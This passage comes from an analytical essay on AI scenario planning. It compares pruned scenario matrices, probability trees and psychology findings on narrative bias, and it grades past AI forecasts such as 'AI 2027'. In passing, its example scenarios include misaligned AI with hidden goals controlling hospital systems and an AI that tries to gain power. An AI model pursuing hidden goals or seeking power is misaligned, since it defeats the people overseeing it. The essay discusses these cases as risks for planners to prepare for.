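The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and kept nine. It dropped factors that it classed as "upstream", meaning that they mattered mostly by influencing something else on the list, or as "downstream", meaning that they mostly followed from it. The nine that remained were:

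- AI agents that reliably do ordinary office tasks
- automated AI research
- effective guardrails against misuse
- a method for keeping very capable AI aligned with its developers' goals
- an American lead over China of less than a year
- a developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors
- powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download
- an escalating race between the American and Chinese governments
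- a binding international safety agreement

The team turned each one into a yes-or-no question with a definite threshold. For example, automated AI research counts as achieved when AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times faster.

Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. The team first ruled out certain pairs and triplets of answers, then grouped the remaining sets into about ten archetypes, merging variations that would not have changed the story much. After drafting these year by year and consulting 20 outside experts, it ended up with the five published scenarios and their paired endings.

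### What pruning throws away

The Centre for Future Generations discarded combinations that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Only the inconsistent combinations, which cannot happen, are safe to discard, because a future that seems implausible may still occur.

The clearest example is an arms race between the United States and China, which was ruled out in futures without automated AI research. The team thought AI would not become a national-security priority without the enormous gains that such research would bring. That judgment covers 128 of the 512 combinations. It may well be right, but governments can also race toward a capability that neither has if each believes the other is close. A defense ministry might especially want to plan for that case, because the two countries would be taking the risks of a race over a technology that had stalled.

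Another of the team's rules excludes futures without an international agreement in which one developer is a full year ahead of everyone else and the American lead over China is less than a year. These conditions seem incompatible if the leading developer is American. But if a Chinese developer is two years ahead, the American lead is minus two years, which is less than one year if the definitions are taken literally, so the rule excludes that future too.

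The team thought a future with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse was quite possible, but left it out as less useful to policymakers than one in which people misuse the models. (The yes-or-no values printed next to the rule excluding it describe the opposite combination, apparently by mistake.) An official considering a ban on such models would want to see both futures, because the one without misuse shows the benefits a ban would give up.

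Before the crossing began, the team dropped the factor that matters most to anyone preparing for takeoff. This was "discontinuous take-off", one of the original 25 factors, in which a leading developer goes from having automated half of its AI research to having superintelligence in less than a month. The team classed it as upstream, reasoning that it mostly makes misalignment more likely. The alignment question captures that effect well enough, but none of the nine remaining questions separates a three-week takeoff from a three-year one. The length of a takeoff also determines whether governments have time to negotiate a treaty, whether competitors can catch up and whether anyone notices a problem in time to fix it.

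Writers can put back some of what the sorting removed. The Centre had also classed a Chinese move against Taiwan as upstream, yet one of its endings, "Hot War", includes an invasion. When DeepSeek and other Chinese companies released strong open-weight models, the team revised one ending of its Take-off scenario to include more developers in more countries. In both cases somebody had to notice the gap, a skill that the writer of a single narrative also needs.

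The British set also has gaps. Even its lowest capability score means systems substantially better than those of 2026, so none of its scenarios shows progress stopping. The Government Office for Science also acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be more widely used, although laws, costs or public hostility might prevent that.

Its treatment of takeoff is a bigger problem. Take-Off is the only scenario of the five with very rapid progress, and it also has misaligned systems, an arms race, concentrated control and widespread job losses. A department whose plan fails in Take-Off cannot tell which of these caused the failure. The set includes no fast takeoff in which systems obey their owners, though that future would call for different preparations, probably aimed more at the owners. Two or three takeoff scenarios that differed in one respect at a time would have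 been more useful, even if they had replaced Slow Burn.

Group decisions may make omissions of this kind more likely. Roth and colleagues cite a complaint that scenario planning has come to give many people equal input, and that the results can drift toward the average. Voting for the most diverse futures, as experts did in the British exercise, should help somewhat, but those experts could vote only on the 13 futures that had already passed the plausibility test.

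Pruning also brings probability back into methods meant to work without it. *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* (Wright, Cairns and colleagues, 2019) describes how scenarios in the tradition behind the 2x2 matrix explore the "limits of possibility" without regard to how likely each one is. A future counts as plausible if the group negotiates that it is broadly reasonable. But a group that removes a future as implausible has in effect given it a probability of about zero, and nobody can check that number later because it was never written down.

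### Trees with probabilities

Some forecasters prefer to state probabilities. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to break their beliefs about AI into a tree of events. They interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting all sorts of events.

The interviewer first asked each expert for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the team defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The experts' average was 17 percent, though most of them already worked on AI risk and the sample was not representative. The interviewer then asked for earlier events that would change that estimate a lot, typically one by 2030, one by 2050 and one by 2070. Each event had to have at least a 10 percent chance, in some cases assuming that the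 previous event in the tree had happened.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster puts the risk at 10 percent. The first event in the tree is that, by 2050, a developer has to destroy an expensive AI system because it tried to gain power. The forecaster gives this a 20 percent chance and would raise the risk estimate to 26 percent if it happened. The estimate if it does not happen must then be 6 percent, because the weighted average of the two branches has to equal the original figure (0.2 × 26 + 0.8 × 6 = 10). If the event happens, the next question might be whether developers still have no reliable way to align AI by 2070. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that they don't, and that the risk would be 50 percent in that case and 10 percent otherwise (0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10 = 26). The chance of both bad events is then 8 percent (0.2 × 0.4), and the forecaster has settled in advance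 on a risk estimate of 50 percent if both happen.

The tree also shows which events are worth watching. McCaslin and colleagues use a measure called value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to a question to change their estimate of the risk. A simple version is the average size of the change. For the first event in the example, it is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 4, or 6.4 percentage points. For an event with a 1 percent chance that would raise the estimate to 60 percent, the average is only about one point, because the event almost certainly won't happen, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls by only about half a point.

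The team turned the interviews into 75 precise questions and had eight superforecasters rate them. One asks whether AI systems in some country will, by 2030, do something like freeze the assets of at least 1 percent of the population for over a year. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on forecasting websites. Even so, the best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths to which the world responds ineffectively, was expected to resolve only about 6 percent of the forecasters' uncertainty about extinction. The ratings came from very few people, who made some of their estimates in a minute or less. The ratings also measure how much forecasters expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much the answers should change them.

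Trees can also leave out discontinuities, but for different reasons. The 10 percent minimum excludes any single event that the expert considers less likely than that, and the value-of-information score ranks unlikely events lower. A tree can still include a rare future that results from a chain of events, since three successive one-in-ten events have a combined probability of one in a thousand. But a sudden jump in capability with no earlier steps is a single event, so the tree omits it if the expert gives it less than a 10 percent chance. The reason for the omission is visible, so someone who gives the jump a 15 percent chance can add it back and recalculate.

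A tree also describes the future in little detail. An official who reads one learns what to watch for and how much to worry, but very little about what hospitals or the job market would be like on any branch.

### The makers' case for several futures

People who build scenario sets for AI usually begin with the poor record of forecasting. Convergence Analysis cites a 2019 tournament on AI progress in which the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance, and a large survey in which AI experts' answers varied with the wording of the questions. In another project, experts and superforecasters debated AI risk for months, with financial incentives to persuade each other, and their views still did not converge. If nobody can say which future is coming, an organization that prepares for only one may prepare for the wrong one, however carefully written the scenario is.

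The Government Office for Science describes AI as a case of deep uncertainty, where people do not know even the range of possible outcomes, and argues that collecting more data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve this. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think through every future and the decisions that lead to it. This concern is reasonable, since a minister might well ignore the Take-Off scenario if it were labelled 5 percent likely.

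The scenarios are meant for testing strategies. According to Wright and colleagues, the aim should be a strategy that performs acceptably whatever happens, which often means escape clauses in contracts and some spare capacity. Suppose a health service is about to sign a ten-year contract with one American AI supplier. In Augmented Growth the contract works well. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier prices fall, so the service overpays for years, while in Transformation Economy the contract makes the country more dependent on the United States. In Take-Off it puts the hospitals under the control of a system with hidden goals. A three-year contract with an exit clause, and enough trained staff to run the wards without AI, would work tolerably in all five scenarios.

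With a single forecast of steady progress, the service would probably have signed the long contract. The test did not require officials to agree on which future was most likely, so those who disagree about AI could still have carried it out together. The test is less helpful when protection is expensive. The spare staff cost money every year, and the hospitals hardly need them in Slow Burn. The Office gives no odds for any of its five scenarios, so a health service that can afford to prepare for only two has to guess which ones to choose.

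## How do one story and several stories affect people's judgment?

A long story can be improbable as a whole even when each step seems likely. If a story about AI has ten steps, each 90 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

Adding a condition to a prediction can never make it more likely. "An AI company loses control of a model in 2028" covers every way that could happen, so it must be at least as likely as "Spies steal a model, its developer drops safety tests to stay ahead, and the company loses control of the next model in 2028." Many people still find the longer version more believable, because it explains how the loss of control comes about. A detailed scenario contains dozens of conditions like these, and readers usually have to guess how likely the whole scenario is.

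Psychologists have studied how stories affect people's judgment since the 1970s, mostly with students and mostly in tasks that took an hour or less. None of the experiments described here was about AI takeoff.

### Detail makes a story more convincing

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) for both events together was 0.47 percent, over three times the 0.14 percent for the suspension alone, even though the joint prediction was more demanding.

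Nobody in Istanbul saw both versions, so no individual forecaster was inconsistent. Those who read the longer version may not have thought of Poland before, and could sensibly have raised their estimates after learning of a plausible route to a diplomatic break. If so, the forecasters who saw only the short version lacked imagination, and the extra detail helped the others.

That explanation doesn't cover everything Tversky and Kahneman found. They asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The students saw both options together, and 58 percent chose the second. When the question gave the age of a different, unrelated man instead, 29 percent of a new group of students made the same mistake. People seem to make this mistake more often when one part of a description helps explain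 another, and good scenario writers work hard to connect the parts in this way.

People also made this error when money was at stake. In another test, students could win $25 if a sequence they chose came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another added a green to the start of it, so the longer sequence could win only if the shorter one also appeared. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 percent chose the longer sequence, apparently because its share of greens was closer to the die's.

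The essay *Burdensome Details* applies these results to predictions about the future and recommends challenging each specific claim, because any one detail can be enough to make the prediction wrong. If a story has China starting an arms race, the reader should ask how the writer knows it will be China. This is good advice for estimating the probability of a whole story, though a story can have other uses.

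Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. He reported in 1978 that those who imagined a Carter victory rated it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found in 1982 that imagining could affect behavior too. About 47 percent of the Arizona residents they asked to imagine using cable television later subscribed, compared with about 20 percent of those who only heard about its benefits. A vivid takeoff story might likewise lead a minister to overestimate the danger, but it might also lead the minister to prepare for it.

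### The story as a sample path

Defenders of single stories can accept the arithmetic and still think the stories are useful. They can treat a story as a sample path, one of many courses events might take, written out in full. Meteorologists similarly simulate fifty possible tracks for a storm, though the storm will almost certainly not follow any one of them exactly. A harbor manager who studies a single track may still notice that the wind would peak at high tide, and that the people who close the flood barrier live on its unprotected side.

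This is close to Kahn's original purpose for scenarios, which was to draw attention to causal processes and decision points, according to a definition that Abdelwahed and colleagues cite. A finance ministry that reads a story about a company automating its research might discover that nobody at the ministry has the authority to ask the company what is happening. That discovery would be useful even if the story were wrong about the company, the month and the model.

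Critics can also misuse the arithmetic, because an outcome can be much more likely than any one route to it. Suppose there are four separate routes to a fully automated AI laboratory by 2030, with probabilities of 15, 10, 10 and 5 percent. Automation then has a 40 percent chance. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in the most detailed route and gets 15 percent has left out the other three routes. The details most worth questioning are those that nearly every route needs, such as enough electricity for the data centers.

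This defense depends on readers treating the story as a sample, but the experiments suggest that many will treat it as a prediction. *AI 2027* names anchoring on one version of the future as a serious risk. A single sample also doesn't show how much the others vary. The harbor manager cannot tell from one track whether the other 49 hit the same port or stay out at sea, so it makes sense to look at several.

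### Do several scenarios make people less overconfident?

When people give a range they are 90 percent sure contains the right answer, the answer falls outside it much more than 10 percent of the time. Psychologists call this overconfidence. Advocates of multiple scenarios hope that people who consider contrasting futures will widen their ranges.

Paul Schoemaker reported tests of this idea in 1993. According to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014), the participants were MBA students who forecast figures such as profit margin or market share for strategic issues they had chosen. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios. The tests had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges anyway when they considered the question again.

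Schoemaker argues that scenarios use one bias to counteract another. Overconfidence makes people's ranges too narrow, while a detailed story makes an extreme future seem more likely than it is, which widens the range. A set of stories could therefore be useful because of the same effect that makes a single story misleading. But the two errors may not be the same size, and enough vivid detail could make people's judgment worse than it was before.

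In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had 186 participants, whom Phadnis and colleagues describe as psychology undergraduates, read no scenario, one scenario or two. The participants then made forecasts for the next fifty years on topics including Chicago's murder rate and the world's population. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts, and reading two conflicting scenarios did not reduce confidence compared with reading one. This weakens the case for recommending a set of scenarios mainly to make officials less sure of their forecasts.

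Phadnis and colleagues treat these results as contradicting Schoemaker's, but the two studies partly measured different things. Kuhn and Sniezek distinguish confidence, the belief that a forecast is right, from uncertainty about which values are possible. In their experiment, the number and type of scenarios did affect uncertainty. In principle, a person can become more confident and more uncertain at once. A finance official might forecast that AI will reduce payroll tax revenue by 10 percent by 2035, with a range of 5 to 15 percent. After reading two scenarios, the official might widen the range to between zero and 40 percent and still feel surer of understanding the problem. The range matters more for setting a budget, but feeling surer can do harm if it leads the official to stop looking for information.

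Other studies also found that scenarios raised confidence. In 1987 Schnaars and Topol gave people past sales figures along with optimistic, pessimistic and middle-ground scenarios. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) report in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* that the scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate. *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice* describes an experiment in which people saw past data and a computer model's forecasts, with a best-case scenario, a worst-case scenario, both or neither. Goodwin and colleagues report that scenarios increased confidence in that experiment too, even when people stated their forecasts as ranges.

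### How a second scenario can distort judgment

Goodwin and colleagues ran an experiment with 68 business students taking a forecasting course at Bilkent University in Turkey. Each student saw 20 weeks of sales for six phones and tablets, forecast the next week's sales and decided how many of each product to make. One group saw only the sales figures. The other groups also received a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, in either a mild or a strong version.

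The researchers had generated sales figures that varied randomly around 125 units with no trend, so 125 was always the best forecast. Students without scenarios missed it by about 17 units on average, those with mild scenarios by about 24, and those with strong ones by about 23. A commercial forecasting program, using only the sales figures, missed it by about 11. The students with scenarios also made worse production decisions.

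The researchers think the students picked the scenario that agreed with the latest sales figure and discounted the other. If sales had just jumped to 150, for example, the optimistic story seemed to explain why, so a student would forecast continued high sales. People already tend to read too much into the most recent number in a series, and in this study a balanced pair of stories made that worse.

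Readers of AI scenarios could easily do the same. After an impressive model release, an official with a set of scenarios might focus on the takeoff story and forget the plateau, then do the reverse after a disappointing release. An official who had read only a takeoff story would not switch back and forth, but that consistency would be of little use if the story was wrong.

The scenarios didn't correct overconfidence either. Goodwin and colleagues used each student's answers to calculate how much random variation the student expected. The true standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, was 12.5 units for half the products and 25 for the others. The students' answers implied around 5 or 6 for both groups of products, with or without scenarios. Only 6 of 408 answers implied too much variation. No group read just one scenario, so the experiment compares a pair of stories with data alone,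 not with a single story.

*Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* compares the effects of seeing one scenario and seeing two, in experiments on product demand and a stock market index. Participants made forecasts assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. Some had seen only that scenario, and others had also seen its opposite. The opposite scenario should have made no difference, because participants were asked only what would happen if the assumed one came true. But those who had seen both were more optimistic about the best case, more pessimistic about the worst case, and more confident in their forecasts.

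This could affect estimates of what would happen if an AI takeoff occurred. A labor ministry might ask its staff how many jobs would disappear within two years of a takeoff. Staff who had just read a quiet plateau scenario might give a higher number than staff who had read only the takeoff story. The ministry could reduce this effect by having separate groups estimate the consequences of each scenario before anyone compares them.

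### Tetlock's experiments with Canada and Japan

Too much imagination can be as harmful as too little. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent many years collecting predictions from political experts, tested this in scenario exercises he describes in *Expert Political Judgment*. He divided experts into "foxes", who are open-minded and draw on many ideas, and "hedgehogs", who rely on a favorite theory. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but not in these exercises.

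Econlib (2006) describes exercises in which Tetlock had experts imagine various scenarios for the breakup of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Beforehand, the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent, as they should when exactly one outcome must happen. Afterwards, every outcome seemed more likely, and in the Canadian exercise the average total was 158 percent.

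The experts also became less accurate because they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. Foxes who specialized in the topic made the largest errors. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss odd possibilities, which limited their errors in this case.

An invented example for AI shows how a total can reach 158 percent. An official gives a takeoff by 2032 a 20 percent chance and no takeoff an 80 percent chance. A workshop then examines four ways a takeoff could begin:

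- An American company automates its research.
- A Chinese company does so.
- A secret military program does so.
- Many small groups get there with a freely downloadable model.

The official reads a convincing page about each and gives each one 12 percent, for a total of 48 percent. The workshop also covers four reasons why there might be no takeoff. The official gives 30 percent to a technical barrier, 30 percent to a chip shortage, 25 percent to a government ban and 25 percent to a collapse in investment. These add up to 110 percent, which brings the overall total to 158 percent.

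The official has judged each future on its own, looking for reasons it might happen. Each story supplies such reasons, and the official doesn't have the competing stories in view. Tetlock writes that as the details accumulate, "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus." Expertise can make this worse. A specialist on Canada can think of good reasons why the Maritime provinces would cling to Ontario and why Alberta might look toward the United States, so more branches seem realistic.

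Dividing all the numbers by 1.58 makes them add up to 100 again, but the official's estimate for takeoff is still about 30 percent, compared with 20 percent before the workshop. If the organizers had described eight routes to takeoff and the official had given each of them 12 percent, the rescaled estimate would have been about 47 percent. The estimate therefore depends partly on how many routes the organizers described on each side, which has nothing to do with AI.

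It would be safer for the official to divide the original 20 percent among the four routes. If 20 percent then seems too low, the official can raise it, but must take the extra points from the other 80 percent and give a reason. The probability trees described earlier require this bookkeeping, but in scenario sets without odds the error can go unnoticed. For example, a reader who gave each of the Centre for Future Generations' ten endings a 15 percent chance would reach a total of 150 percent, even before counting the many futures the Centre had removed.

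Tetlock's accuracy result is weaker evidence than the inflated totals, because it comes from only two topics. Probabilities that add up to 158 percent are a mistake whatever happens, but accuracy depends on the outcome. Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty in 1995 by about one percentage point, and if slightly more people had voted for it, experts who took a breakup seriously might have looked wise.

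Training may help. In a later forecasting tournament, organizers gave participants less than an hour of training a year in either scenario development or probabilistic reasoning. According to Collins in *Better forecasting*, the scenario training covered best and worst cases, hidden assumptions and the rule that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100 percent. There is little evidence that teaching people about their biases improves their decisions, but Collins considers this training a rare exception. Any AI scenario workshop could easily add an hour on the 100 percent rule.

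### Experts deciding on real investments

Better estimates matter mainly because they may lead to better decisions. Phadnis and colleagues mention a 2013 experiment by Meissner and Wulf in which scenario planning made students less prone to framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, an official might accept a safety rule when told that AI companies would keep 90 percent of their revenue, but reject it when told that they would lose 10 percent. The students also reported making better decisions, though people's opinions of their own decisions are not very strong evidence.

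Phadnis and colleagues wanted to test people with relevant experience, so they held three one-day workshops for American transportation agencies. Participants, such as company owners, freight executives and government planners, considered which roads, railways, ports and other infrastructure to invest in over the next 30 years. The agencies intended to use the answers in their planning.

The team produced four scenarios with the 2x2 matrix method and used three or four in each workshop. It assigned each expert to one scenario at random, keeping a similar mix of professions in every group. The experts gave their recommendations before seeing any scenario. They then read their assigned scenario, watched a video about it, discussed it and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in that future. After lunch, everyone saw all the scenarios and compared the votes.

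Most judgments changed, but overall confidence barely did. At a port where experts assessed 15 investments, 198 of 285 judgments had changed by the end of the day, while average confidence went from 81.1 to 81.4 percent. At a state transportation department, 55 percent of judgments changed, and the spread of confidence levels again stayed about the same. Some experts became surer and others less sure, depending on the investment.

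The morning sessions show that studying a single scenario can move experts' real-world recommendations toward what would suit that scenario. At the port, the experts changed 62 judgments about investments that their group had voted useful in its scenario, and 63 percent of those changes favored the investment. They changed 70 judgments about investments the group had voted wasteful, and 69 percent of those changes went against the investment. These shifts occurred even though other groups in the building were studying quite different futures. The measure is a little circular, since the same experts cast the votes that defined "useful" and "wasteful", but the result fits the earlier findings about imagined events.

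After one scenario, experts changed 37 percent of the judgments they had been certain about beforehand, compared with 71 percent of all judgments. An AI scenario may have the least effect on officials who are already sure that takeoff is imminent or that it's nonsense.

The third workshop, at a federal agency, offers the best evidence that a set of scenarios changes decisions in a useful direction. For 13 types of infrastructure, 27 experts chose among four strategies, which ranged from committing to specific projects to setting aside money that the agency could allocate later. They chose the least flexible strategy 65 percent of the time before the workshop and 50 percent of the time after working with several scenarios. One of the more flexible strategies rose from 12 to 23 percent of choices, and the most flexible rose from 7 to 11 percent.

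An AI ministry would probably want a similar shift, for instance from building one large computing center to keeping money in reserve until it knows what it needs. But the workshops had no control group of experts who spent the day discussing infrastructure without scenarios. The questionnaire also indicated which strategies were more flexible, and after a day spent on uncertainty, participants may have guessed which answer the organizers wanted. Flexibility can also be the wrong choice. In a fast takeoff, money in reserve might be worth little if a secure data center takes three years to build.

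### From short experiments to AI takeoff

There are fairly strong reasons not to rely on one story. Detail can make its events seem more likely than they are, and even experienced planners tend to adjust their recommendations to fit the future they have just studied. Using several stories doesn't reliably reduce overconfidence and can make forecasts worse, so the case for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. Its most promising benefit is a preference for flexible plans, but the evidence for that comes from 27 people at one agency.

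Balarezo and Nielsen (2017), in *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, reviewed 137 articles and also found too little evidence that scenario planning benefits individuals or organizations. Much of the evidence was anecdotes from practitioners describing their own work. They found no evidence for preferring one way of building scenarios over another. Experiments in which students read two short stories can't settle whether a matrix is better than a tree, or whether either is better than a long narrative.

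The accuracy tests are also somewhat unfair to scenarios. Goodwin and colleagues designed their sales figures to contain no real change, so responding to a story about change was always a mistake. Canada, the subject of Tetlock's exercise, stayed together. But planners use scenarios mostly to prepare for abrupt changes. A fair test would need many cases in which some trends broke and others continued. A method that made people's judgments slightly less accurate in ordinary years could still be worth using if it made them much more accurate in the year of a takeoff, but these experiments can't show whether scenarios do that.

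Short tasks also can't show how scenarios affect judgment over time. Phadnis and colleagues note that their experts used the scenarios only once and were not accountable for their recommendations. Nobody checked whether the new preferences lasted until the next budget. A planning team that returns to its scenarios every few months might learn to use them better, or might become attached to them. Spending half a year writing a scenario is also very different from spending twenty minutes reading one, so these results are weak evidence of what the *AI 2027* team learned from its own drafts.

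A government could test these effects at modest cost by randomly assigning a few hundred officials to read a single takeoff story, a set of contrasting scenarios or an ordinary briefing of the same length. The officials would then estimate the probabilities of the main outcomes, give date ranges for a few events and divide an imaginary budget between preparations. Repeating the questions six months later, after some new AI models had come out, would show whether the effects lasted and whether those who read the set of scenarios had switched to whichever one fitted the latest news.

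## How accurate have AI scenarios been?

Several AI scenarios are now old enough to compare with events. Most of the results so far concern ordinary years, when a writer could predict much of what happened by extending trends. Nobody can yet check any scenario's account of a takeoff.

### *What 2026 looks like*, five years later

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Collier (2026) reviewed it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and found that much of it had come true. In the story, AI companies earn enough in 2023 to recoup the cost of training their models, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did pass $2 billion in annualized revenue (a month's revenue times twelve) by the end of that year. By 2025, developers in the story focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them work longer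 before answering, in "bureaucracies" of cooperating AIs. This fairly describes the agents companies now sell. Useful AI assistants arrive in 2026 in the story, and they did arrive that year.

The story's wrong predictions are as specific as its correct ones. In the story, the chip shortage eases in 2024, but it actually got worse. The story also has American restrictions on selling chips to China starting in 2024, two years after they really did. Kokotajlo expected developers to produce agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used math, coding and web research problems. His biggest miss was about propaganda. In the story, AI-driven persuasion and censorship lead Western liberals and conservatives to use separate sets of technology by 2026. Kokotajlo told Collier that he was probably wrong about this, though he isn't sure how large the effect of political bots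 has been, since the people who run them don't publish their results. He also underestimated, among other things, the number of regular chatbot users, expecting hundreds of millions by 2026 when there are more than a billion.

An outside reader graded the first three years in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), which breaks the story into 35 predictions:

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
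|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share of predictions that were fully correct fell from 78 percent for 2022 to 44 percent for 2024. Technical predictions were generally more accurate than social ones. One prediction that impressed the grader was that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. A commenter pointed to a 2024 model that used roughly 3 × 10²⁵.

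These grades are rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland. Careful readers can also disagree about the same prediction. Kokotajlo wrote that no substantially bigger models would appear in 2024. The outside grader lists this among the three most impressive predictions, while Collier counts it as wrong because companies did train some bigger models that year.

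### The stories nobody remembers

People still talk about *What 2026 looks like* because its predictions did well. It apparently grew out of a workshop whose invitation, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, offered participants a place in a collection of such stories, but nobody appears to have graded the others. Kokotajlo also told Sun that he had written scenarios at AI Impacts before *What 2026 looks like*.

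If 20 people each wrote a story with a 10 percent chance of looking impressive five years later, there would be about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one would. A story that impresses readers in 2026 may therefore have been lucky. Kokotajlo told Collier that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years."

Luck probably doesn't fully explain the correct predictions, since several of them didn't follow from any obvious trend in 2021. But the 35 predictions are not independent. If investment in language models keeps growing, the predictions about revenue, hype and training costs are all likely to come true.

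In the essay, Kokotajlo challenged future critics to produce a story they had written in 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. This is a reasonable way to find out whether anyone did better, but finding out how much luck was involved would require counting the equally detailed stories that did worse. Grading the whole 2021 collection by one set of rules would take little effort, and we would learn more about the format from that than from another review of the collection's best-known story.

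*AI 2027* mostly avoids this problem because it became famous within weeks of its publication in April 2025, before anybody could know how accurate it would be.

### Scoring the pace of *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) score their numerical predictions by pace. A score of 1 means events are moving at the scenario's speed, 0.5 means half as fast, and 2 means twice as fast.

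OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in early April 2025. In the scenario, leading AI companies reach $500 billion in June, two to three months later. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October, about six months after the scenario came out. Dividing the scenario's time by the real time shows that OpenAI's valuation grew at 0.33 to 0.5 times the scenario's pace, depending on the exact days.

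OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. But on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real programming problems, the scenario had the best score rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5 percent, which was less than a fifth of the predicted gain.

In February 2026 the authors estimated that overall progress was running at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that speed, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

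The 65 percent figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 gives 75 percent, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this gave computing power too much weight, so they averaged by category and reported 65 percent.

The authors should also have expected a score below 1. In Astral Codex Ten's launch post, Scott Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five plausible futures would be slower. The story reaches artificial general intelligence in the second half of 2027. Kokotajlo's median forecast at publication was 2028, which implies an average pace a little under 0.8 times the story's. Lifland's median of 2031 implies about 0.4. The February score fell between these two values.

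By the summer of 2026 the score had risen to about 75 percent, with a range of 70 to 90 percent depending on the method. Part of the rise may come from the AI Futures Project's removal of old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which would cover the SWE-bench miss. Removing them is reasonable because a deadline missed a year ago is weak evidence of current speed, but it means the two percentages are not strictly comparable.

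The story's qualitative predictions have a mixed record too. Most of its descriptions of 2025 held up, such as agents that were impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. But in the story, the leading company's rivals are three to nine months behind, whereas the real American companies were within about two months of each other. The story also has China's government consolidating its AI projects in mid-2026, which the authors concede has apparently not happened. They predicted that Chinese models would be about six months behind, close to the actual gap of about seven months.

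Some of the most important claims can't be graded yet. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can check a statement like "the model was aligned" until something goes badly wrong.

### Who keeps the score

Authors who grade their own predictions choose what counts as a prediction, how to average the results and when to retire an old prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo published their spreadsheet, so others can redo the calculations, but outside checks are still useful. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) looked at the predictions for mid-2025 and found events about one month behind the story. Only six months had passed since publication, so events had covered about five months of the story in six, or about 0.83 times the predicted pace. As the check acknowledges, these were also the easiest predictions to get right.

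Scenarios can also be compared with forecasts made without a story. Epoch AI, a research group, analyzed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress in 2025. Their median forecasts were nearly exact on two difficult tests, one in mathematics and one in machine learning research. On SWE-bench they expected 88 percent by the end of the year, and the result was 81 percent. *AI 2027* was also too optimistic about this test. The respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $16 billion in combined annualized revenue, but the companies had over $30 billion. On these topics, people answering separate questions did about as well as *AI 2027*, which took a team more than half a year to produce, although they did worse on revenue.

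Survey respondents who expected machines to outperform human workers at everything by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as those who expected this later. If people with such different views of the 2030s are equally good at predicting 2025, an organization can't use accuracy about 2025 to decide whom to believe about a takeoff. Kokotajlo made a related point to Collier when he said that his 2021 story covered the change from text predictors to chatbots to agents, while *AI 2027* has many more technological transitions in less time.

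The statistical model published alongside the story has held up less well than the story. One of its inputs was the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of coding task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability. The graph that the authors shared contained an error. Real progress ran at 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path that the model actually produced. Whether progress was behind schedule or slightly ahead therefore depends on which curve counts as the prediction.

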